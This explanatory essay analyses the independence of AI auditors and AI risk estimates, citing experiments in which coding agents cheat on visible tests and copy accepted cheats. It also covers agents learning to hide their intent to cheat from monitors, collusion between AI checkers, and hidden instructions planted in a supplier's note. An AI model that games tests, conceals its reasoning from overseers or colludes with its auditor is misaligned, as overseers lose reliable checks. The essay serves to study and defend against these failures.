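That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because teams in which somebody cheated may have had problems that made cheating more tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the file's contents. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

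Even in teams whose shared file was still empty, where agents had no bad example to follow, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and received this sentence, 30 cheated.

### Correlation through contact

Two checkers that share training data may make the same mistake even if they never communicate. In Vaid's experiments, the agents' behaviour changed with what they saw of one another's work, although the model's weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same.

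The controlled results for GPT-4.1 allow a rough estimate of the error correlation this produces. Suppose one agent cheats 9% of the time and a second agent sees its work, labelled as accepted. The second agent cheats 86% of the time if the first one did and 9% of the time otherwise. Both agents then cheat in 0.09 × 0.86, or 7.7%, of cases. If the second agent could not see the first one's work and their choices were independent, both would cheat in 0.8% of cases. Seeing the first agent's work raises the error correlation from 0 to about 0.6, higher than the average of 0.39 that Kohli found between separate judges.

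Contact also spread cheating through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two programming problems, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents given the second problem cheated, which suggests that the spread depended heavily on the task.

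Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, a reviewer running the same model as the workers rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so the model could recognise the violation. Yet 34% of the workers that then saw a cheat in the shared file cheated too, although nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected". The file still showed them code that passed the test. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

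Warnings worked much better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

These agents were all writing code, so the experiments do not show that auditors would behave the same way, but the risk is plausible. A checker might notice that the fire database omits automated buildings, then see in a log of earlier audits that five estimates with the same gap had passed. If it treats those approvals as permission, it will approve the sixth. An insurer that later counted the six approvals as independent opinions would be badly misled.

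### Drexler's case for diverse critics

According to an older argument, many AI systems can check one another even if nobody trusts any single one. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that collusion among very capable AI systems to deceive people is fragile and easy to prevent with the right design.

Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see one another's actions. It becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as their histories, knowledge and goals diverge. A designer can also use several critics, any one of which can expose a deception, give each system only the information its task requires, and start every task with a fresh copy that has no memory. To deceive people, a system would then have to trust many unfamiliar systems to keep quiet. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay that adapts this argument, examines what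 would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish AI.

Vaid's teams had several of the features that Drexler advises against. Most contained copies of one model, and their members worked over several rounds with a file that everyone could read. The results therefore do not refute Drexler, and some support the proposed design. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline.

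But the agents in these experiments failed together without a common interest. They had no plan to deceive anyone and gained nothing from their teammates' cheating, so making collusion unprofitable will not necessarily stop agents from imitating one another.

Having more agents can make imitation more likely. If each of 256 agents has a 1% chance of cheating without an example to follow, there is a 92% chance that at least one will, and the others may then copy it. Having many critics helps if one objection can stop a bad estimate, but not if one approval can set a precedent.

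Results varied by model. Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model tested and in two open models from other developers, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. A team that included such an agent would have at least one member to report faults. Choosing that member by developer would be unwise, however, because in a study by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

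### Remedies that are cheap for machines

Random assignment costs almost nothing when the auditors are software. A regulator could draw an auditor from a pool for each estimate without paying for travel or waiting for an appointment. This would stop insurers from choosing the most lenient auditor. But if the pool contained ten copies of one model, random assignment would not reduce the errors they share.

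Back-checking a random fifth of the estimates adds only about a fifth to the computing cost of checking, if each check costs the same. A checker that approves ten faulty estimates would have an 89% chance of facing a back-check on at least one of them. The regulator should choose which estimates to back-check after the checker has reported, so that the checker can't detect which ones will be tested. AI models sometimes behave better when they suspect a test. The back-checker also needs different data or methods, or it will probably confirm the first checker's mistakes.

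Hidden test cases are easy to run but harder to write. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The equivalent for risk estimates is planted faults. These have to look real, because a checker could otherwise learn to report only the obvious fakes. Unlike a back-check, a planted fault reaches the checker before it has reported, so the checker might recognise it.

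An operator can also keep each AI checker from seeing the others' verdicts until it has submitted its own. This would be difficult with human auditors, who talk to colleagues and remember old cases. The operator can start each AI checker without a memory and leave the log of past approvals out of its files. The checker would lose any useful lessons in the log, so the operator might give it past faults that outcomes or back-checks had confirmed, but not the record of what earlier checkers approved.

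### Remedies that depend on the operator

The fixed fee and accuracy pay changed how Gujarat's auditors worked because the auditors kept the money. A language model's fee goes to its operator, who also chooses the model, writes its instructions and may control its training. An operator that earns more when its checker approves more prices can select a lenient version before the regulator draws any names, and every copy will be equally lenient.

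A central pool would therefore have to pay the operators at a rate that does not depend on the verdicts, and it would need several competing operators to choose from. Vigilant pay would also have to take money from an operator that missed a fault. A deployer that was liable for the damage would have a similar reason to want accurate checks. These payments would help little if the insurer ran the checker itself, because it would be paying its own department.

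An operator could reproduce accuracy pay by training the checker to match the back-checks of its work. But training can change a model's behaviour in ways the operator neither intends nor notices, a risk that Gujarat's auditors did not pose to the same extent. Vaid describes research by Baker and colleagues in which AI agents kept cheating after a monitor of their written reasoning became part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, they learned to leave their intention to cheat out of that reasoning. An operator that trains on back-checks should therefore keep some out of training and let another party choose and score those.

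## A proposal to grade the independence of AI auditors

In Gujarat, an auditor's independence depended on who chose and paid it. An AI auditor can be independent in that sense and still run on the same model as the system it audits, or rely on logs that the audited company can edit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose three separate grades for every audit, each from 0 to 3, which the auditor would publish with its opinion.

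### What the three grades measure

The first grade covers who controls the auditor. The second covers how much *substrate* the auditor shares with the audited system. An AI system's substrate is the technical components it depends on, such as its model family, training data, tools, safety filters and host. The third grade covers who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | Who could secretly alter the evidence |
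|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | Model version, tools, filters and host | The audited system, which wrote the account itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or host, but not the model version | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, by inventing a record at the start |
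| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component, and fixed-rule programs repeat the key checks | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The audit's grade is the lowest of the three. Even a regulator-appointed auditor gets a 0 if it runs the audited company's model and reads the system's own account of its actions. Roy and Singh's insurance critic would also get a 0, because it runs on the same model as the agent whose draft it reviews.

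For evidence to score 2, the system has to sign each record and add it to a log, and an outside witness has to keep a digest, a short code computed from the log's contents. If anyone changes a record later, the log will no longer match the digest, but this check cannot detect a record that was false from the start. For a 3, the system must also run on hardware that certifies which code produced the record, though this does not show that the code behaved correctly.

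### Seven steps for a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical AI agent that matches a company's purchase orders with invoices and delivery receipts and flags discrepancies. They consider four faults. A supplier's note may contain hidden instructions that stop the agent from flagging a discrepancy. The agent may miss a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. An operator may rewrite the log of discrepancies. Finally, the agent may secretly coordinate with the agent that audits it.

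Suppose the company's internal audit team checks the agent in a conventional way, using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. The seven steps are:

1. The auditor lists the procurement agent's tools, credentials and memory, and the systems it can act on. It makes the same list for the auditing agent.
2. It records who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each agent. Both belong to the same company, though to different teams, so the first grade is 1.
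3. It compares the two substrates as they actually run. The agents share a model family and the software that connects them to company data, so the second grade is 0. If a vendor won't disclose its components, this grade cannot exceed 1.
4. It grades every record that the opinion will rest on and takes the lowest result. The provider controls the logs, so the third grade is 1.
5. It tests the procurement agent, for example with a planted supplier's note. These tests have to run on a substrate at least one grade away from the agent's own, which rules out the second agent.
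6. A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion signs it.
7. The report gives all three grades, the overall grade of 0 and the minimum for a system that risky.

The company gets the same overall grade as if the procurement agent had certified itself. An external firm could earn a 2 by using another vendor's model, a fixed-rule matching program and records from certified hardware. The matching program would catch the duplicate invoice every time, and the digest would expose a rewritten log. To reach 3, the firm could keep the same technology but would need a third party to appoint and pay it.

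Step six is a problem for a fully automated economy, where no person does this work. Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems gather evidence but not issue the opinion, and they offer no substitute for the human signature. Making the auditor's operator liable for a wrong opinion would preserve some accountability, but no person would exercise the judgement the signature is supposed to represent.

### Why more auditors of the same kind stop helping

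The second grade rests on a model of *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail for one reason, such as a shared part. Engineers have long used such models for backup safety systems. Let g be the probability that shared components make every system miss a given fault. If that doesn't happen, each system misses the fault independently with probability q. The chance that k auditors with the same substrate all miss it is

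g + (1 − g)qᵏ

Adding auditors shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the chance never falls below g.

Suppose g is 0.1 and q is 0.2. Each system then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, of faults. Compare these auditors with one that has a different substrate and also misses 28%, but independently of the audited system:

| Auditors | All auditors miss the fault | The audited system misses it too |
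|---|---|---|
| 1 with the same substrate | 28.0% | 13.6% |
| 2 with the same substrate | 13.6% | 10.7% |
| 3 with the same substrate | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| 10 with the same substrate | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 with a different substrate | 28.0% | 7.8% |

The last column treats the audited system as one more reviewer, which raises the exponent to k + 1. One auditor with a different substrate does better than any number of auditors with the same substrate, although it is no more accurate than any one of them. It would keep this advantage even if it missed up to about 35% of faults.

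The result assumes that systems with no shared component err independently, but some faults are hard for every system. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points in g come from such faults, so the different auditor misses them too. If its total miss rate is still 28%, the share of faults missed by both it and the audited system is now 10%. The share is also 10% for a large panel with the same substrate as the audited system, but it is still higher, at 13.6%, for a single auditor from that panel.

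Measuring g is also difficult. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the paper's calculations, pointed out that pairwise correlations like those from the nine-model panel set only an upper limit on it. With a miss rate of 10% and an error correlation of 0.44, g could be anywhere from zero to 4.6%. The common-cause model predicts the same results for two reviewers as a model where g is zero and faults vary smoothly in difficulty. With nine reviewers, 4.64% of faults get past all of them in the common-cause model, compared with 0.94% in the other. An insurer would need to test at least three reviewers together to tell the models apart, and probably more if g is small.

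If g were at its upper limit of 4.6%, nearly half of each reviewer's misses would have a common cause. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, the expected share is about 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems of diverse design. Buying models from several vendors may therefore leave much more shared error than safety engineers normally accept, so a grade of 3 for substrate also requires fixed-rule checks.

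### The audit that surfaces 5.9% of faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many of the procurement agent's missed faults the conventional internal audit would both catch and report. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a common cause. Both agents then miss 9% of all faults for a shared reason and about 0.01% by coincidence. The second agent therefore catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, the audit surfaces

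0.099 × 0.6 = 5.9%

of the missed faults.

This figure covers only the hidden instructions and the duplicate invoice, the two faults that the audit could in principle detect. The audit finds neither the rewritten log nor the secret coordination because, under the model's assumptions, nobody can detect them without tamper-evident records. The figure also excludes any faults that the human team might find without its agent.

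Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the common-cause share of 0.90 and the reporting probability of 0.6 rather than measuring them. When they varied the share from 0.80 to 0.95 and the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

Measured correlations suggest that 5.9% is too low. That figure uses a common-cause share of 0.90, which implies an error correlation of 0.89. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, which would raise the figure to about 11%. Kohli found an average of 0.44 between different models from the same family, which would raise it to about 30%. Both measurements come from short questions, so they are only a rough guide to an audit of invoices.

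The reporting probabilities for external auditors look too high. In the model, a firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it catches, and a firm appointed by a third party reports all of them. In Gujarat, auditors that the plants hired reported only about 35% of violations. They probably failed to detect some of the rest, but 90% still seems optimistic for an auditor whose client can replace it. At 35%, the external firm with the different substrate and certified records would report 30% of hidden-instruction faults, down from 77%.

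### Is the lowest grade a fair summary?

The argument for using the lowest grade is that anyone who wants an undeserved approval needs to exploit only one weakness. A bribed auditor will approve a faulty estimate, an honest auditor with the same blind spots as the system it audits will miss the fault, and forged evidence can mislead even a careful auditor with a different substrate. An average could hide one weak grade behind two strong ones.

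The paper's own results show how well this works. The last column gives the share of missed faults that each audit surfaces, for whichever of the four faults it handles worst:

| Audit | Three grades | Lowest | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different substrate, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
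| Internal team, different substrate, certified records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| External firm, another vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| External firm, different substrate, certified records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

One audit with an overall grade of 1 surfaces 0%, while another with the same grade surfaces 51.6%, more than an audit with a grade of 2. The grades have no common unit, so a 1 for control may not be as serious a weakness as a 1 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander recognise this, so they want auditors to publish all three grades.

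They also compared the lowest grade with other summaries across all 64 combinations. After rescaling, the lowest grade overstated an audit's worst-case result in 27% of combinations, while the average overstated it in 92%. Multiplying the three grades overstated it in only 16% but understated it in 34%, whereas the lowest grade understated it in 23%. This is a strong case against averaging but a weaker one for the lowest grade in particular, since the comparison relies on the model's declared numbers.

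The worst case matters most when somebody is choosing which weakness to exploit. For honest mistakes, such as the gap in the insurer's fire database, the average over all kinds of fault may be more useful. The regulator's auditor with the provider's logs finds an average of 46.5% of faults, which is much better than you would expect from its overall grade of 1.

### Records that are genuine but incomplete

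Evidence graded 3 can still mislead, because the grade does not cover what the evidence leaves out. For example, every entry in a fire database may be signed, witnessed and true even if the database contains no automated buildings.

Ghanem and Al-Bander take a real example from Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure and applied the grades to its own records. Certisyn had read 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times. It excluded 82 addresses because the readings might have been partial. For 74 of those, the reading had stopped at the same size limit of about eight megabytes. A digest of such a reading would be correct only for the first part of the content.

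Under the proposal, each important record would therefore state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what its makers excluded and why. If a database were labelled as covering staffed warehouses, an auditor would know not to rely on it for an automated one. Without such a label, the auditor could draw conclusions only about the cases the record contains. The label helps only if the people who built the database know about the gap and disclose it.

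The grades also leave out false alarms. An auditor that flagged every invoice would catch every duplicate, so the report has to include an auditor's false-alarm rate wherever someone has measured its performance.

### Juries, agreement limits and random re-audits

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes testing AI agents before they may sign contracts or spend money. The tests cover whether an agent obeys constraints, rejects made-up claims and adapts its behaviour in ethical dilemmas. An agent's weakest result determines its tier, and each tier caps the total penalties the agent could owe on its open contracts. Unlike Ghanem and Al-Bander's lowest grade, which measures the independence of an audit, this lowest score measures the agent's reliability.

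A jury of at least three models with different architectures scores the tests. The jurors' agreement must fall between 0.4 and 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Periodic "meta-audits" replace jurors that agree too closely with the rest. In Baxi's earlier work, juries of three models had a kappa of about 0.69 to 0.75.

These limits are a poor test for shared error. Suppose half of the estimates that a jury reviews are faulty, all the jurors misjudge the same 10% of estimates, and each juror errs independently on 8% of the rest. If the errors fall equally on faulty and sound estimates, two jurors have a kappa of about 0.74, which is within the limits. Jurors that erred independently on only 1% of estimates would have a kappa of 0.96, high enough for a meta-audit to start replacing them. Planted faults would distinguish the jury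 with the large blind spot from the excellent one.

The random re-audits are more useful, because an agent can change after it passes. At each time step, the chance of a surprise audit is

1 − e^(−μt)

where t is the time since the last audit and μ is higher for agents in higher tiers. If μ is 0.1 per month, the chance is about 10% one month after an audit and 45% after six months. An agent's certified scores also decay with time, and any change to its weights cancels the certificate immediately. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades describe a single audit, so a regulator could combine them with this schedule. But if the same jury did every re-audit, it would keep missing the same faults.

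Baxi also lets agents earn money only from tasks whose results a machine can verify. A program can verify that an estimated probability of fire is between 0 and 1, but not that 1 in 10,000 is the correct value. The proposal would therefore have to exclude estimates of rare harms or approve them after checking only their form.

The paper claims to prove that the economy never becomes less safe as more agents join, but this is false. It defines safety as the agents' average robustness, weighted by how much each could owe. If an agent with a robustness of 0.6 joins one with 0.9, and both could owe the same amount, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The cap on each agent's penalties does not depend on this claim.

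### What European law and the ISO standard require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Depending on the system, its provider either assesses it internally or has it assessed by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses.

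For control, Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal assessment a 1 and assessment by a notified body a 3. The 3 seems too generous, because a notified body that the provider chose and paid would earn only a 2 under their definition. They also point out that the Act's assessment rules do not cover shared substrates and that its logging rules do not require tamper-evident records.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, delaying the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, and those for systems covered by EU product-safety laws until August 2, 2028. Organisations that already assess products under some of those laws may, under certain conditions, also assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026. The regulation makes the European Commission responsible for assessing some systems that its AI Office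 supervises, if they need a third-party assessment before sale. This arrangement comes closer to a 3 for control because the assessor is a public authority.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. It applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes a company uses to manage its AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of its clauses. A certifier may not outsource its certification audits, advise its clients on managing AI, data protection or risk, or do their internal audits, even under another name. The general certification standard that ISO/IEC 42006 builds on also requires certifiers to show that financial pressure does not compromise their impartiality.

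These rules concern the certifier's relationship with its client. The client can still pay the certifier, so the certifier scores at most 2 for control. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the standard doesn't address shared substrates or tampering with evidence. The standard describes auditors as people, with at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and one year related to AI. The certificate covers the management system, not a product, so a certified insurer's fire estimate could still be wrong.

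*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would go further on control for audits of leading AI developers. It calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and disclosure of auditors' financial ties. It also calls for alternatives to payment by the audited company and for a body that audits the auditors. Its four assurance levels depend partly on how much the auditor must rely on the developer's word. The auditor can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now.

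The UK's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026 for the public sector, deals directly with risk estimates. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it lets teams use models to help estimate a risk's likelihood, but doesn't address whether those models share components with the system under review. It also recommends testers who are independent of the project team, but those testers could use the same model family as the system. A team could therefore follow the advice and lower its recorded risk based on an audit that would be graded 0 for independence.

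## Risk bounds that come with a proof

Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade for substrate requires fixed-rule programs to repeat an audit's key checks. Such a program could check every step of a risk estimate if the estimating system supplied a mathematical proof with it. The insurer's software, for example, would have to prove that the chance of a fire is at most 1 in 10,000 under stated assumptions. The checker would be a small program with no learned components, so it could not pick up blind spots from the estimating system's training data.

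Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People rarely do this by hand because it takes too many steps, but a computer can do it even for a proof that nobody could read.

### Certifying 17 million lines in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

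The certification depends on four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools then confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

Checking the proof took far less effort than finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker, con-leche, checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 threads. The statement of the hypothesis takes up only two lines of Lean, but a reader also has to trust Mathlib's definitions of its terms.

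A proof checker tests only whether each step follows the rules, so it can't be swayed by a false argument that sounds plausible, as an AI reviewer can. Nobody had to understand the Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis to certify it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the proof for human readers, and its 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

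### When two proof checkers failed together

Proof checkers can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's *kernel*, the small component that checks proofs, accepted it because of a missing check. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that a different programmer had written in a different language.

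The false proof got past both programs through unrelated bugs, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

This proof exploited two unrelated bugs that would rarely let the same ordinary mistake through, so the correlation between the checkers' errors on ordinary mistakes would have been a poor guide to whether both would accept it. An AI that keeps searching until its checkers accept a proof could find such a combination of bugs. When writing *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to.

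Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, because its author knows of no case in which one caught an error that had passed a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, although the bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from proofs people relied on.

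Breitner has since supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent. It also doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, which is the one component that nobody has verified. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, therefore recommends also running con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, because the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to share a bug.

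### Proving the wrong statement

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, by which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious translation of the theorem into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

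People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A translation that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice. In October, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader could easily have assumed it.

The written explanation of a proof may also differ from what the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. Even if they are right, the Lean theorem is still proved. With a risk bound, however, an insurer might read in the summary that the bound covers all fires when the computer checked it only for electrical ones.

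### From a theorem to a bound on harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs to control the risks of AI systems. The design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example that a warehouse has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down each year. A *verifier* certifies that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

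One kind of proof gives each state in the model a risk score. The verifier checks that no score is negative, that every harmful state scores at least 1, and that the average score after the next step is never higher than the current score. The chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most the starting score, because a higher chance would raise the average score above the starting score.

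A very simple model of the warehouse over one year could look like this:

| State | What can happen next | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No fire yet | A fire starts with probability 1% | 0.0001 |
| Fire | The sprinklers fail with probability 1% | 0.01 |
| Building destroyed | Nothing further | 1 |
| Fire put out, or year over without one | Nothing further | 0 |

From the first state, the average score after one step is 1% of 0.01, or 0.0001, which is no higher than the current score. The second state passes the same check, so the model has a proved bound of 1 in 10,000. A realistic model would have far more states, and finding suitable scores for them could take a long search, but checking the scores is much easier.

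Now suppose the 1% failure rate for sprinklers comes from routine tests. In real fires, the pump often loses power, so the sprinklers fail 10% of the time. The true risk is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the proved bound, although every step of the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking, while the system runs, whether the model's assumptions still hold. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, weather and road layouts, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. If the car met conditions outside the model, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of safety rules. The warehouse could monitor the pump's power supply in the same way, but only if somebody had realised it mattered.

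### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much such mistakes matter for very small risks. Let X be the harm and A the event that the argument for the risk estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A proof bounds only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose that bound is one in a million, the world model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and harm has a 10% chance if it is. The total risk is at most

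0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so tightening the proved bound to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

The correction can also be small. If the proved bound for the warehouse is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is 9% above the bound. Ord and colleagues aim their method at risks with very low estimates and very high stakes, where even a small chance of a flawed argument can outweigh the estimate.

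They divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The underlying theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculations. If T, M and C stand for getting each of these right, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Proof checking can bring P(C) close to 1, which is valuable because calculation errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets. JPMorgan made such an error when it divided by a sum instead of an average. A proof checker would have caught this if the specification had defined the change correctly, but it would not have detected the stale prices.

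If, for example, the theory has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the model and the calculations each have a 1% chance, the argument has a 2.1% chance of being flawed. Perfect proof checking lowers this to 1.1%. To reduce it further, someone has to improve the model or find another argument.

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. Suppose two world models each have a 1% chance of being wrong, both support the bound of one in a million, and harm again has a 10% chance if both are wrong. The total risk falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000 if their errors are independent, but only to about 1 in 2,500 if their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

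Shared error remains a problem even with a perfect proof checker. If one AI system writes a world model and a similar system reviews it, both may overlook the same detail, such as a pump's power supply. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that as computers do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. In a fully automated economy, machines would have to do this auditing too.

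### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that physical and social systems are too complex to model accurately enough for such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

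(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a proof shows that the warehouse's control software never shuts off the sprinklers during a fire, but the model the proof relies on has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each day. The guarantee then has only about a 96% chance of holding for a year. To guarantee a failure risk below one in a million for the year, the daily chance of a modelling error would have to be below about 1 in 365 million, which is too low for anyone to establish by observing warehouses.

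The model can also list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. This avoids having to predict people accurately, but if the list includes arson, the insurer may be unable to prove any useful bound on fires.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI would have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan, so accurate world models must be possible wherever such an AI is a threat. This is a reasonable reply for deliberate harm by a very capable AI. It doesn't help with accidents, because a warehouse can burn down even if nobody could have predicted it. Even for deliberate harm, the AI's knowledge may not be in a form that a verifier can use.

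Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the fire model, a reviewer who sees "the sprinklers fail with probability 1%" can ask where the number came from, which is harder if an AI system reports only the final risk. They also accept that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as a sensor, so the approach looks much weaker for a bank run than for a machine.

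### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded. Its original aims were to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

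In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

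Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. By May 2026 the tools were fully funded, and the programme had chosen cybersecurity as the first area in which to apply them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The firewall would have to come with a proof that covers every possible input, not just those that somebody tests.

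Ammann's plan describes no finished application. The best precedent it cites is HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The plan lists risk assessment as a possible later application. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency. A proof of consistency would not expose a faulty fire database.

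### Which risks a proof can cover now

Software is the clearest case because its code already describes precisely what it does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A cyber insurer could use such proofs to rule out certain kinds of attack on those libraries, but it would still have to estimate the risk of stolen passwords.

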